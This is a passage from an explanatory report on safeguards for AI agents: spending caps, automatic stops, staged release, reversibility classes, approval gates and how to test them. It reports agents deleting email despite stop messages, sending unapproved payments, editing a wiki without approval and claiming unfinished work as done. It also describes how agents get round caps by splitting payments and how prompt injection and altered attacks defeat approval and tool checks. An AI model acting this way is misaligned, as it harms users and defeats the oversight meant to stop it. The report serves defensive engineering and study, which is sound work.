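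Outside observers suspected a decimal or interface error, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). The version rebuilt by Wang, Alam and colleagues assumed that the agent mixed up its units, but it did not if Pash's reconstruction is correct. A cap of $500 per transfer, enforced by the wallet's software, would have blocked the payment either way. The loss was probably smaller than the headline figure, since the recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000, and selling such a large holding would tend to lower the price.

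Other people had put far more into the wallet than Pash's own $50,000, which he might reasonably have thought was the most he could lose. A cap on outgoing payments stays the same however much comes in. If the wallet holds an asset whose price moves, applying the cap also requires a price from a source the agent can't change. The drawback is that a person has to make or approve any legitimate payment above the cap.

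### How splitting evades a cap

The fictional shop needed a daily total as well as a cap on each refund, because an agent can split a large payment into small ones. With a cap of $500, Lobstar Wilde could still have sent $441,000 in 882 transfers, which would take less than 15 minutes at one per second. An agent doesn't have to be devious to do this, since smaller payments are an obvious thing to try when the wallet rejects one for being too large.

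A cap per period solves this only if it counts the right total. The table lists some ways the shop's refund agent could pay more than its owner intended.

| How the payment is split | Example | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Into smaller amounts | Five refunds of $100 on one $500 order | Add up refunds per order as well as per day |
| Between customer accounts | One person claims from five accounts | Add up payments per bank card |
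| Between tools | A refund, then a voucher, then store credit | Charge all three to one budget |
| Into simultaneous requests | Fifty refunds arrive before the software records the first | Deduct each amount from the budget before paying it |

Software can enforce a spending budget by deducting each payment from a balance and refusing any payment larger than what remains. Deployers can limit the cost of running the model in the same way, so that an agent stuck in a loop eventually stops. The budget has to be stored where the agent can't increase it, and it has to survive a restart. If the balance resets with each new session, as Lobstar Wilde's memory of its holdings did, a crash restores the agent's full budget.

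### Knight Capital and automatic stops

Nine months after its mishap with test data, Knight Capital suffered a far larger loss when its software failed to enforce a limit on the total it traded. Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders to send to the market. The router still contained a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This routine had counted the shares bought and stopped when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the routine.

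In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old routine's on-switch. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August, orders carrying the switch reached that server and started the old routine, which kept sending child orders without registering that it had finished. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million. The loss brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

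The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would have been useless. Knight had a suitable limit, $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but no software connected it to the router. People had to watch the monitoring screen, which sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

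By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these had built up evenly, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have tripped within the first second, long before anyone at Knight could have understood what was happening.

An automatic stop is a program outside the agent that tracks a measurement and blocks further actions when the measurement passes a threshold. It can work without identifying the fault. The SEC's order notes that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A shop could likewise compare refunds paid with parcels returned, and stop the agent when refunds exceed returns by too much. Microsoft says that a shutdown has to cancel the agent's credentials and tokens. If it only closes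 the program, another copy may keep acting with the same token.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm, since a false alarm halts legitimate work and a stop in the middle of a job may leave a customer with a cancelled order and no refund. If the threshold is too tight, staff will get used to restarting the agent without checking why it stopped. The deployer should decide beforehand what state a stop leaves things in and who may restart the agent. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old routine there too and increased the losses.

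### Delayed execution

A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. Railway had such a system before the PocketOS case. Abdelwahab describes a program that records a request to delete a volume, calculates when the deletion is due and waits until then. In the loss formula, a delay longer than people need to notice and cancel the action reduces the loss from it to almost nothing.

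The delay is useful only if somebody finds out in time to stop the action. A deletion on a Friday afternoon with a 48-hour delay becomes final on Sunday afternoon, when the office may be empty. So the system should notify a person immediately, and the agent should have no command that shortens the wait. Deployers also can't delay everything. A customer will accept a refund that arrives tomorrow, but a crashed website needs immediate repair.

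### CrowdStrike and staged release

In a staged release, a change goes first to a small share of users, and the rest receive it only if nothing goes wrong. The security company CrowdStrike released its main software this way, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent out its frequent updates to threat detection rules without these stages.

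On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, when the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The tests all accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. The tool that checked new rules also assumed that the program would supply 21 values. Several earlier updates of the same type had worked, but this one needed the missing value, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

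CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. It took ten days for about 99% of the affected software to come back online. If the company had first sent the update to a representative 1% of the affected computers and waited to see the result, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

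The company has since added stages for these updates, with a waiting period between stages, and lets customers choose when to install the updates. But the updates are meant to catch new kinds of attack, so customers in the last group now wait longer for protection.

Deployers of agents could easily repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. They may release new code in stages but change a prompt, a tool description or the model for every user at once, because these changes feel minor. Any of them can make every copy of an agent fail in the same way.

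A staged release also finds only the faults that occur during the early stages. Knight had installed its code on a few servers at a time over several days, but the trading programme that used it didn't start until 1 August, so the stages revealed nothing. For rare faults, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of failure in each use, assuming that failures are independent. The CrowdStrike fault would have appeared almost immediately. If an agent misreads a returns policy once in 1,000 refunds, the deployer needs about 3,000 refunds to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Two pilot shops with 20 refunds each a day would take 75 days to get there, and someone would still have to notice the bad refund. Few companies will wait that long, so caps have to remain in force after the release is complete.

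### What developers actually use

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM, each from a different product team. Every developer picked one risk their team had tried to reduce and described the controls they had used. The table shows how many mentioned each kind of control.

| Control | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Predetermined actions, responses or output formats | 15 |
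| Checks on the agent's output or actions, often by another model | 14 |
| Filtering of data going in or out | 11 |
| Access control over data and tools | 9 |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 |
| Human confirmation or revision of actions | 7 |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Timeouts | 3 |

These developers seem to rely more on giving the agent fewer choices than on limiting amounts or speed. The timeouts include task budgets, but the study has no category for payment caps or staged release. The counts probably understate how common each control is, since a developer who talked about data leaks had little reason to bring up timeouts. All the participants worked at one company and had already dealt with these risks, so other developers may well do less.

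Twenty-two of the 35 developers mentioned the engineering work that limits require, and 12 mentioned a loss of performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product becomes. This objection is strongest against removing tools. A cap set well above normal use should interfere much less, because the agent rarely reaches it.

Seventeen developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because those controls also ran on AI models. Some had written their access rules as instructions to the agent, and one conceded that such constraints "are not really constraints". So some of the nine who reported access control may have had no boundary that a server enforced. A few developers designed the agent's actions so that someone could undo them, though two pointed out that this isn't possible for every action.

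## Making actions reversible and approving those that are not

Caps and narrow permissions limit how much an agent can do before something stops it. The lasting damage also depends on what the deployer can undo. If an agent overwrites a file, the deployer can restore a saved copy in a few minutes, but nobody can take back a patient's records once the agent has emailed them to a stranger. Deployers can design many actions to be reversible, which leaves fewer for people to approve.

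### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading an order | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
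| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Charging a card, which the shop can refund | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing someone's access to a system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing will do it | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action can be fully reversed only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the people in charge can restore that state with the access they already have, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose an agent changes a price from $40 to $4. An audit log that shows the old price meets the first condition. But the shop still needs someone with permission to change the price back, and if customers have already ordered at $4, the change was not fully reversible.

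An action's worst effect determines its class, and an unfamiliar action counts as irreversible until someone classifies it. A tool's class can change with its input. For example, a database tool may read data with one query and delete it with the next. The classes don't measure severity, so a deployer also needs a harm limit. Publishing the wrong lunch menu is irreversible but trivial, while a $5,000 refund is compensable but could hurt a small shop.

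Waghmare and Sufi drafted classifications for 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They rated 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are irreversible and only 15% are restorable. These are counts of tools and don't measure how often agents use each one.

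The ratings are also unreliable. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The draft had put 31 of the sampled tools in the restorable class, and Sufi put only two there. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and mostly approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches. Approving proposals this way also weakens approval gates. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who could perform the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. Those facts vary between deployments, so a deployer can't look up a tool's class by name.

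Tool makers' labels are no substitute. The protocol lets a maker mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but has no label for compensable actions. Ten tools rated irreversible in the draft carried a read-only label.

### YoloFS, a filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 207 of them, an agent had done harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. Of the cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% were unrecoverable, 31% were easy to fix and 29% took considerable effort. The unrecoverable share is probably lower among mistakes in general, since people who recover a file quickly have little reason to report the problem.

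The researchers then built YoloFS, named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run without asking permission. It is an operating system layer between the agent and the computer's real files, and it works in three ways.

- **Staging.** When the agent writes, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the real file alone. The agent sees its own changes as if they were real. At the end, the user sees a list of the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit anything itself.
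- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions too, so the user can see what went wrong.
- **Permissions.** Discarding changes does not help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS also controls reading. The user can allow access to a file or folder, make it read-only, forbid it, or ask to decide each time. In the last case, YoloFS pauses the program and names the file it wants. If nobody answers in time, it refuses.

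Suppose an agent builds a program that relies on a library an attacker has tampered with. During the build, the library tries to read the user's login key and alters some settings. YoloFS pauses the read and asks the user, who refuses. YoloFS then shows the agent the refused read and the changed settings. The agent restores the snapshot from before the build and chooses another library.

To do this without slowing the computer down, YoloFS stores the contents of changed files separately from their names and locations, so renaming a huge file requires no copying. YoloFS also logs every change, so it can rebuild any earlier state. In a test that repeatedly built the Linux kernel, it ran about as fast as an ordinary filesystem, apart from 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

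Zhong, Liao and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to tidy up code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed the unexpected changes in eight tasks and reversed them, though nobody had told it to look for any. It accepted the damage in the other three. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The real files were still intact in all 11 tasks, but in those three, saving them depended on the user reading the list of changes. The projects were also tiny, between 10 and 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to spot in a project that small than in a large one.

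YoloFS did not interfere with routine work. On 112 file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and prompts fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 prompts by using a sandbox, and it completed every task.

YoloFS's main limitation is that it covers only files. If the agent sends an email or changes a record in an online service, discarding its file changes does not undo that.

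### Compensation, soft deletion and backups

Outside systems seldom allow an action to be undone exactly, but some allow compensation, a later action that makes up for the effect of the first. A shop that charges a card by mistake can refund the money, though the customer's statement will still show both entries and the shop may have paid a fee. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a refund does not by itself show that the harm was limited. If the charge caused the customer's rent payment to bounce, the refund does not repair that.

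A task with several steps needs a compensating action for each. Suppose the shop's agent replaces a broken kettle by reserving a new one, booking a courier and emailing the customer. The software can release the reservation, and it can cancel the courier for a small fee, but it cannot unsend the email, so the email should come last. Then, if the courier booking fails, the software can release the kettle before the customer has been promised a replacement. Database engineers call a sequence of steps with compensating actions a saga. The deployer should write the compensating actions beforehand, because Trofimov and Novikov found that an agent that improvises a recovery may make things worse.

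Soft deletion hides a record but keeps its contents for a set period, like the recycle bin on a computer. Unlike a delayed deletion, it takes effect at once, so the agent can keep working. The agent's credential must not allow it to empty the bin, and the period has to be longer than people take to notice a loss. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten noticed only later. The bin can't keep everything forever, because a customer may have a legal right to the erasure of personal data.

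Backups allow recovery from actions that nobody thought to make reversible. They have to be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them, as the loss of PocketOS's backups showed. Restoring a backup loses any changes made after it was copied. If a shop copies its order database at 2 a.m. and an agent wipes the database at 5 p.m., the shop loses 15 hours of orders. If the shop also saves a log of changes every five minutes, it loses at most five minutes of orders. The shop also has to stay closed during the restoration, which may take hours for a large database.

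### How undo fails

Restoring an earlier state can destroy data. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent's tool edited a file, and then a second edit, like one a colleague might make, changed a different paragraph. One program restored the saved copy of the whole file, which removed both edits. A second, more cautious program did not restore a file that had changed since the agent's edit. A third compared the saved, edited and current versions and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, it left the decision to a person.

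The same problem was harder to detect in a database test. The agent's tool created a table, and another user's row was added to it. Deleting the table also deleted the row, but the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared those two states would have counted this as a perfect recovery. In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, an instruction to go back one step removed a contributor's newer work and left the agent's change in place. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe for weaknesses, so the results don't show how often undo fails.

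An agent restored from a saved state can also repeat a payment. Harnesses sometimes save an agent's state so that it can resume after a crash. If the harness saves the state at noon, and the agent pays an invoice at 12:05 and crashes at 12:10, the resumed agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. Restoring only the files leaves the agent's state unchanged, so the agent may still hold the belief that caused its error, as often happened in the failed runs described earlier.

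To prevent a second payment, the deployer needs a record of outside effects that restoring the agent does not erase. ACRFence, a system that Waghmare and Sufi cite, keeps such a record and uses it to limit what a restored agent may retry. Many payment services also accept a unique key with each request and will not pay again if they receive the same key. Software should derive the key from something fixed, such as the invoice number, because an agent that generates a new key for each attempt can still pay twice.

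A disclosure cannot be undone. A company can delete a public post, but it cannot delete other people's copies or make readers forget what they read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. A leaked password is a partial exception, because changing it makes the leaked copy useless from then on.

An agent can also disclose data while doing what looks like harmless reading. To fetch a web page, it sends the page's address to an outside server, and the address can contain private data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of agents under attack and picked out 29 in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule requiring approval before every write would have caught 18 of them. A rule that also required approval before a web request to an unapproved address, once the agent had read any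 data, would have caught all 29. This second rule added only nine approval prompts across 1,209 ordinary runs.

### Approval fatigue

When a deployer can't make an action reversible, the usual safeguard is to require a person's approval before it runs. How well this works depends on how closely that person reviews each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times gradually stop paying close attention.

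According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

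Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose, and might have been more careful at work. Even so, people who had seen few prompts missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue can explain the later fall from 17% to 5%, but not those early misses, so reducing the number of prompts would solve only part of the problem.

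*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, suggests that people who review code carefully are not much more careful when approving an agent's actions. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Telling staff about past incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

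*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that a third of surveyed practitioners had become less careful with approval prompts over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

People outside software do somewhat better when they have few decisions to make, but they still approve many actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people approve or refuse each of 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day. They blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task, but 12 of them approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

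Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, mostly because people approved the rest when asked. Standing rules are effective only if people are willing to set some of them to "never".

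Anthropic's automated check is now the default for most Claude Code subscribers. By the company's figures, it does far better than people clicking through prompts, but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Because it is itself a model, it may also share some of the agent's blind spots. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Whether the reviewer is a person or a model, deployers should calculate the harm limit on the assumption that the reviewer will approve the action.

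### Showing effects instead of commands

Most approval prompts don't give people enough information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues cite "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 incidents and flaws in their study.

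Sometimes even a clear description of the next step does not tell a user enough to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a user who doesn't know how the agent made the file has no reason to refuse.

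The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt displayed.

| Contents of the prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those inputs, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
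| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better prompts more than halved the unsafe approvals, though people took twice as long over each decision. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. After adjustment, the result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt and only 12 decisions to make, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

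An approval prompt should also state whether the action is reversible, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. "Run this command?" is much less useful than "This deletes 4,000 orders. The newest backup is nine days old." A separate program has to produce the warning from the actual data, because an agent that is mistaken about what it is deleting will also describe the deletion wrongly.

### Approving each step or a batch

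Asking for approval before every step can stop a mistake before it does harm, but produces the most prompts. A single review at the end takes less attention, but comes too late to stop anything the agent has already sent.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that places checks within a task to minimise the total time people are expected to spend confirming the work, finding and correcting errors, and redoing later steps. Of 48 people who tried it, 81% preferred it to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The method assumes that people can redo the work after finding an error, so it cannot be used to decide where an irreversible action needs approval.

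People seem to look harder at a plan than at a single command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and many rejections may have nothing to do with safety. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent's later commands will follow it, unless software checks them against it.

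Reviewing finished changes before they take effect, as YoloFS allows, avoids that gap, but a batch of changes can become too large to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of the developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Listing deletions and any changes outside the agent's assigned folder first may help.

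The choice of method depends mainly on which actions the deployer can delay. File changes can wait for a batch review, and so can many emails and payments if the agent puts them in an outbox. An action that must take effect immediately and cannot be undone needs its own approval, and these requests should be rare enough that people read each one.

### A gate outside the model's memory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an AI agent to her main email account. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on a computer in her home. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". Her approval requirement existed only as that sentence in the agent's context. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

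Yue's real inbox was far bigger. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record of a session gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. This is called compaction. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explained that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It then began clearing out old mail. Over about two minutes she sent it three increasingly urgent messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. Fortune (2026) reported that she told her followers she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

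Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, while Fortune says the agent deleted the entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them. If the emails went to the trash, Yue could probably restore them, in which case her mail provider's soft deletion protected her better than her instruction did.

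Afterwards, the agent saved a rule against bulk operations without approval in its own memory. This rule may last longer than the original instruction, but it still works only if the model receives and obeys it. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent had lost an instruction through compaction. They note that a better model alone cannot solve this, because no model can follow an instruction that is missing from its context.

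A gate outside the model's memory could start by giving the agent a credential that lets it read emails and suggest changes, but not delete anything. To delete emails, the agent submits a list to a separate program, which holds the only credential that allows deletion. The program shows the owner the list and waits for approval, which the owner gives directly to the program. That approval covers only the emails on the list, so if the agent changes the list, the program needs new approval. Compaction cannot remove this gate, because the program never relies on the agent's conversation. Even if Yue's agent had lost her instruction, it could not have deleted emails without her approval. The owner also needs a stop button that cancels the agent's credentials, since typing "stop" only gives the model another instruction.

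### Sorting six ordinary actions

The table applies all this to the fictional shop's agent. The daily numbers are invented.

| Action | Times a day | Class | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 300 | No effect | Lets the agent act |
| Edit a product page that is not yet public | 20 | Restorable | Saves every version and lets the agent act |
| Refund up to $100 | 20 | Compensable | Lets the agent act within the $5,000 daily limit |
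| Suspend a customer's account | 2 | Hard to recover | Asks a person each time |
| Email a customer | 60 | Irreversible | Sends standard messages at once and holds the other ten for review |
| Delete last year's invoices | 1 | Irreversible | Moves them to an archive that the agent cannot empty |

An employee can reactivate a suspended account with a click, but the customer may have missed a delivery or a sale in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to people's access in the "hard to recover" class.

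Under the suggested policy, an employee would have to approve every email the agent sends, and with 60 prompts a day the staff would soon approve them without reading. So the shop makes an exception for standard messages, such as delivery notices, which the agent can send without approval. Software fills in the address and the details from the same order, so the agent has little opportunity to send one customer's information to another. The ten messages that the agent writes itself wait in an outbox, where an employee reviews them in two batches.

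The AI can move the invoices to an archive instead of deleting them. Archived invoices can be restored, so the move doesn't need an approval prompt. An employee can empty the archive once a year after checking that the company no longer has to keep the invoices.

Asking staff to approve every action would produce 403 prompts a day. With this arrangement, they decide on only two suspensions and two batches of five emails, which is few enough that they might read each request.

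## Testing whether the safeguards work

The fictional shop now has refund caps, an archive that its agent can't empty and an outbox for unusual emails. Its owner still has to find out whether they work. Knight Capital had a limit too, but no software connected it to the orders. A deployer can test an agent's safeguards by deliberately causing the errors they should stop, using a copy of the system with invented customers and fake money.

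### Replacing the agent with a script

Watching the agent at work is a poor way to test the limits placed on it. A good model may go for months without requesting a refund above the cap, so the owner doesn't learn whether the payment software would refuse one. The first tests therefore replace the model with a short script that has the same credentials, tools and network access, and that makes the most harmful calls they allow.

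Wang and colleagues tested their ROGUE-AI replications with scripts before running any model on them. A reckless script had to cause harm when the hazard was present and none in the control, and a careful script had to finish without setting off the harm check. The shop needs similar comparisons. If the reckless script fails to overspend, the cap may have stopped it, or the script may contain a mistake. The owner can find out which by rerunning the script on the test copy with the cap off. Running the careful script on an ordinary day's refunds tests whether the cap blocks legitimate ones.

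The owner should write down the expected result before each test, so that nobody can explain away a bad one afterwards.

| Safeguard | What the script does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| $100 cap on each refund | Requests $101 | The payment service refuses |
| $5,000 daily cap | Requests 60 refunds of $100, some at the same moment and some after a restart | No more than 50 go through |
| Separate test system | Uses the test credential on a stand-in for the live database | The stand-in refuses |
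| Archive for old invoices | Tries to empty it, then to shorten how long it keeps files | Both attempts fail |
| Approval gate | Asks to suspend an account, receives a refusal and sends the command anyway | The account stays active |

The last test matters because some gates are only advisory. Jarmak describes reviews that record a rejection but don't stop the agent from carrying out the action. If the reviewer in the test always approves, such a gate behaves exactly like one that blocks rejected actions.

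A gate also depends on the person who operates it. The owner can add harmless imitations of dangerous requests to the queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the staff refuse. If they refuse 20 out of 20, the 95% upper limit on the share of such requests they miss is still 14%.

A scripted test covers only what its author thought of. A cheap model told to follow every instruction it reads may find ways around the safeguards that the author missed, but if it does no harm, that is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. Wang and colleagues found that even a reckless model stops when the task gives it no reason to continue.

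### Checking the result

After each test, a separate program should compare the payment ledger, the order database and the log of sent emails with their earlier state, because the agent's own report is not enough. Jarmak cites an evaluation in which one model submitted finished work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. The program should also check records that the task gave the agent no reason to touch.

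The checking program may itself be faulty. For example, it might read yesterday's copy of the database and miss errors made since then. The owner can test for this by damaging one record on purpose and confirming that the program reports it.

Once the scripts have passed, the real agent can replace them, but testing it takes more than a few runs. In one ROGUE-AI replication, GPT-5.6-luna edited a wiki without approval in one of three runs, then in 12 of 30 when the researchers repeated the test. An agent that causes harm in 40% of runs will complete three runs without causing any about one time in five. Fifteen harmless runs are still compatible with a harm rate of up to 20%, and thirty with up to 11%. A cap on a payment server is much easier to test because it should respond to the same request the same way every time.

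### Timing the stop and the restore

The loss formula includes the time to stop, which the owner has so far had to guess. To measure it, the owner starts the reckless script without warning the staff, and notes when the payment service accepts the first wrong refund and when it accepts the last. At five $100 refunds a minute, the shop loses $500 a minute. If the daily cap has failed and stopping takes 12 minutes, the shop loses $6,000, which is more than its limit.

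The owner should measure the time to the last accepted payment, even if the dashboard shows the agent as stopped before then. Some payments may still be in a queue, and the payment service might accept a cancelled token until it expires. The owner should time the automatic stop alone, then switch it off and time the staff alone. Staff will probably take longer in a second test at a weekend.

For the restore test, the staff get an empty server and a deadline, and they rebuild the shop from its backups by following the written instructions. The owner records how long they take to get the shop accepting orders and how many recent orders are missing. The shop's log of changes should limit the loss to the last five minutes of orders.

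During the recovery test, the agent's credentials stay disabled, along with any others it could have reached. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass a test while relying on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery. PocketOS's backups shared a volume with the live data, so they would have failed this test at any time before the deletion.

The owner should also crash the agent at chosen moments. Jarmak proposes five points in a job for this, from before the work starts to after the system has saved the result. The most dangerous for the shop is after the payment service has paid a refund but before the agent has recorded it. A script can stop the agent there, restart it and check that the customer received only one refund. Random crashes would rarely hit this gap, because it lasts a fraction of a second.

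All these tests need repeating after any change of model, prompt, tool or credential. The cap on the payment server doesn't depend on the model, but a new model may take routes the old one never tried, and a new tool may spend money outside the budget. The automated tests are fairly cheap to repeat. Running another model through ROGUE-AI's replications costs $0.54 to $47, depending on the model, although building the tests cost more. Restore drills take staff time, so a small shop may run a full one only a few times a year and after changes to its database or backups.

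### Which defences held in ROGUE-AI

For about half of their replications, Wang and colleagues added defences from the original incident reports or the vendor's fix. They then altered some of the tests so that the agent could do the same harm in a way the defence might not detect. The table pools the results for all five models.

| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm after the test was altered |
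|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from and where it is going | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | No altered test |

Without defences, the models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs. The rows cover different incidents, so they give only a rough ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 21 of the 26 harmful runs in which instructions and labels were the defence, which suggests that how well this defence works depends heavily on the model.

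The jump from 4% to 28% for tool checks is the most useful result for a deployer. Most of the checks that failed had looked at the form of an action, which was all the altered tests changed. A check on the action's effect should be harder to get round. In one replication, a supplier changed its tool after the user had approved it. When the approval was tied to the tool's name, the agent did harm in 15 of 16 runs. When software compared a fingerprint of the tool's description with the approved one before every call, the agent did no harm in 16 runs. The 28% is therefore weak evidence about spending caps. The study groups them with checks that match text, but they count money however the agent sends it.

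Data-flow tracking did well, though it can only stop harms that depend on where data goes. It would probably not have prevented Replit's agent from wiping a database.

The perfect score for confirmation calls for more caution, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired or bored. The score shows what an approval gate could achieve with an ideal reviewer, whereas Anthropic's human testers refused fewer than 14% of dangerous commands. It also rests on few situations, since each model's 27 runs came from nine set-ups, each run three times.

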